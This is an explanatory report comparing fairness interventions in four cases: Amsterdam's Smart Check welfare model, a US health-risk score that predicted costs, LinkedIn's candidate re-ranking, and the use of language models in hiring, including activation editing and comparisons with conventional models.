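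The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to fall 2024, but the more detailed accounts agree on 2023.) The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. A data scientist who had worked on the project objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision to accept bias.

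#### Who could check the model

Outsiders could examine Smart Check unusually well because the city released its code, documentation and several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing records of individual applicants, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the newsroom received totals for eight demographic categories. The newsroom therefore had to trust the city's figures. When city staff repeated part of the analysis, they couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report.

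The public record was much less useful. Before the pilot, the city described the system in the Algorithm Register, a national register of government algorithms. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, as last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. The pilot cast serious doubt on the first claim and contradicted the second.

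People who might have been investigated had less influence than the auditors. A 15-member council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some features, then urged it to abandon the experiment. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. The accounts don't establish whether that bias appeared, but the results for parents show that his general concern was justified.

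### A health score that predicted costs instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programs that provide extra nursing and help coordinate care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these scores at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its program. The score didn't use race, but at that cut-off Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

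The developer had trained the model to predict health costs, which stood in for illness in Mittelstadt and colleagues' example. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, costs were about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients on average. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that compared it only with actual costs would have found little wrong.

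Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label, a more drastic form of pre-processing than relabeling or reweighing. They trained new models on the hospital's data and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3%. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

With group-specific thresholds, the hospital could have selected the same share of Black patients, but it would have chosen the Black patients with the highest predicted costs, who aren't necessarily the sickest. Changing the label corrects how patients are ranked within each group and doesn't require the hospital to use race when choosing them.

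If the number of places is fixed, the change from 14.1% to 26.7% means that at least one place in eight goes to a different patient under the new label. The patients who would have had those places lose out, but this is defensible if the program is meant for people who are sick rather than people whose care is expensive.

The company that made the score then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the company and the researchers used a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. All of these comparisons were offline, and the study didn't measure whether patients became healthier after a hospital switched to a new score.

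Independent researchers could find this bias because they had scores, costs, medical records and race for the same patients. A patient, or a hospital with only the scores, couldn't have found it. An outsider can easily understand the correction, but discovering that it was needed took much more data than checking a set of weights does.

### LinkedIn's ranking of candidates

LinkedIn sells recruiters a search tool that ranks possible candidates. A woman who meets a recruiter's criteria gains little from appearing on a page of results the recruiter never opens. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), written by LinkedIn employees, describes how the company re-ranks candidates so that the proportions of men and women near the top match those among everyone who meets the search criteria. LinkedIn chose post-processing because it works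 with any scoring model and is easier to add to an existing product.

LinkedIn tested re-ranking live by showing some recruiters re-ranked results and others the ordinary ones. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The company found no significant change in its business measures, including how often candidates accepted recruiters' messages, and extended the system to all users of its recruiting tool.

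These results come only from LinkedIn, which, unlike Amsterdam, didn't give outsiders the means to repeat the analysis. The test also measured what recruiters saw and how candidates responded, not whom employers hired. A man may have lost an opportunity when the system moved him from the first page to the second, even if the average response rate stayed the same.

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a broader policy that separates re-ranking from correcting a model. One part of the policy, "equal AI treatment", applies to the model, and the other, "product equity", covers everything else LinkedIn does to make outcomes more equal. When a model distributes scarce opportunities, equal treatment by default means something close to calibration by group. When opportunities aren't scarce, as when members browse job recommendations,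 the model instead has to meet a minimum standard of quality for each group.

A calibrated ranking can still put most women near the bottom. In LinkedIn's example, a search finds 80 men and 20 women and shows them on five pages of 20. If the women have slightly lower scores, a calibrated model could put nearly all of them on the last pages. Re-ranking puts four women on every page, but women are still a fifth of the candidates. LinkedIn also uses "diversity nudges", which tell recruiters when their search underrepresents women. The nudges are meant to make the pool itself more diverse, for example by suggesting that recruiters consider additional skills or broaden their search. LinkedIn classifies both re-ranking and the nudges as product equity.

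When a model fails the equal treatment test, the policy requires engineers to look for the cause first. They then try remedies that don't use demographic data, such as collecting better training data or finding relevant features that the model lacks. If those fail, they may use demographic data when the model makes predictions. At that point the company generally prefers post-processing to in-processing because post-processing is easier to interpret and to hold someone accountable for. This is one of the few statements by a large company about which stage it prefers and why.

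The policy keeps affirmative action out of the model. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that affirmative action requires research on how people use a product, that its legal and social context can change, and that a correction inside a model could go wrong later if nobody maintains it. They acknowledge that equal treatment, as they define it, may preserve existing inequality and can harm underrepresented members. Whether LinkedIn's products reduce that inequality therefore depends on the product equity half of the policy, which the paper only outlines.

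### Language models in hiring

An employer that uses a language model to screen résumés usually can't change what the model learned, because the model's developer controls the training data and often gives customers access only through a web service. The employer can write instructions for the model, adjust its answers or, if the employer can run the model itself, change the calculations that produce those answers.

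Instructions are the easiest option, since an employer only has to add a sentence telling the model not to discriminate. In simple tests, this had seemed to remove most of the bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that it stopped working reliably when the hiring task included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between races or sexes, even with instructions against bias. Where differences appeared, the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

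They also tested a change to the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. They compared the activations for text associated with different races or sexes to find a direction that distinguishes them. If $h$ is an activation, $u$ is that direction (with length 1) and $m$ is a neutral midpoint, the edit is roughly

$$h' = h-\big((h-m)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

The edit sets every résumé's activation to the same neutral value along the direction for race or sex and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It reduced the differences in interview rates to under 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to under one, while mostly preserving the model's performance.

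Editing activations applies the idea behind fair representations to a model that someone else has already trained. It requires group labels to find the direction to edit, but not for each new applicant. An employer can use this method only if the model is open or the provider offers editing as a service. Karvonen and Marks could edit the open models they tested, but not commercial ones such as GPT-4o. The edit is also not guaranteed to remove group information stored in other directions.

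Output adjustment needs less access to the model but more data about applicants. An employer could use the model to score candidates, then re-rank them or set group-specific thresholds, as with any other score. The employer needs to know each applicant's group, have legal permission to use that information, and preferably have a score rather than a yes or no.

Employers can check for the most direct kind of bias by submitting the same résumé under different names, which requires no access to the model's internals. Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable. Karvonen and Marks found that models picked up demographic clues from details such as a candidate's college, and that the resulting bias didn't show in the models' written reasoning. All of their tests were offline, so they don't show how an intervention would affect real applicants.

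#### Language models against conventional methods

An organization whose data are already in a table can avoid these problems by training a conventional model. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional models with GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive language model, in offline tests on six tasks from census income, COMPAS and credit default data. The paper tested eight conventional fairness methods, covering all three stages and some combinations, and eight ways of choosing labeled examples for the language model's prompt. The conventional methods averaged about 76% accuracy and the language model about 69%. The average gap between groups in the rate of favorable predictions was 7.6 percentage points with the conventional methods and 14.8 with the language model.

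Nearly two thirds of the difference in gaps comes from one task, predicting reoffending with race as the group attribute. The language model's gap there was 61 points with no examples in the prompt. With examples, it ranged from 11 to 61, depending on how the researchers chose them. One method, which deliberately mislabeled some examples, also reduced accuracy to 44%, worse than a coin toss. Examples in a prompt are easy to change, but their effect is hard to predict. In the credit data, the gap between age groups was only 1.8 points without examples, and six of the eight methods made it larger.

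Li and colleagues repeated the census tests with four stronger models, including GPT-5. The conventional methods did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini when neither was given examples (83% compared with 77%), but both had a 26-point gap between men and women. Newer models are now better than all four, so these results may not hold for the best current models.

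Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, which Li and colleagues attribute to test sets with equal numbers of people for every combination of group and label. Switching to samples with the natural proportions more than doubled the average gap in favorable predictions. That increase makes sense, because balancing the labels removes the difference in base rates. But the gap in true positive rates also grew by 50%, and balancing shouldn't affect that gap much, since it is measured only among people with the same label.

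Noise probably explains much of that increase. Each test used 512 people, and a natural sample of that size from the census data contains only about 19 high-income women, compared with 128 in a balanced one. With so few people, a true positive rate can easily be off by 10 points or more. Because the study counts every gap as positive, random errors increase the average gap instead of canceling out. The balanced tests did make language models look fairer on demographic parity, but the evidence for the same effect on equal opportunity is much weaker.

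The language models in the main comparison also had only 16 examples to learn from, while the conventional models had the whole training set. Fine-tuning language models on all the training data improved the results substantially. The fine-tuned models beat conventional methods in 37.5% of the comparisons of predictive performance, but never significantly beat them on fairness. These results are a good reason to prefer a conventional model for loan records, but they are weaker evidence about hiring, where much of the useful information is in text that a table leaves out.

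### Where the predictions held

The usual prediction is that changes to data are easier to audit but less powerful than changes at later stages. Each of the four cases is relevant to part of this prediction or to related ones about flexibility and harm, but none directly compares all the stages.

| Case | What it bears out | What it doesn't bear out |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check (offline, then live) | Balanced training data don't guarantee balanced decisions, and correcting for one attribute can make results worse for another | That an intervention outsiders can easily read has effects they can easily predict |
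| Health-risk score (offline) | A biased label needs correcting before training | That data-level methods are weak, or that problems in the data are easy for outsiders to find |
| LinkedIn's re-ranking (live, company's figures only) | Post-processing is easy to add to an existing system | That greater fairness must make a product less useful, at least by the company's own measures |
| Language models (offline) | Less access to the model leaves fewer reliable ways to correct it | That removing group information must greatly reduce performance |
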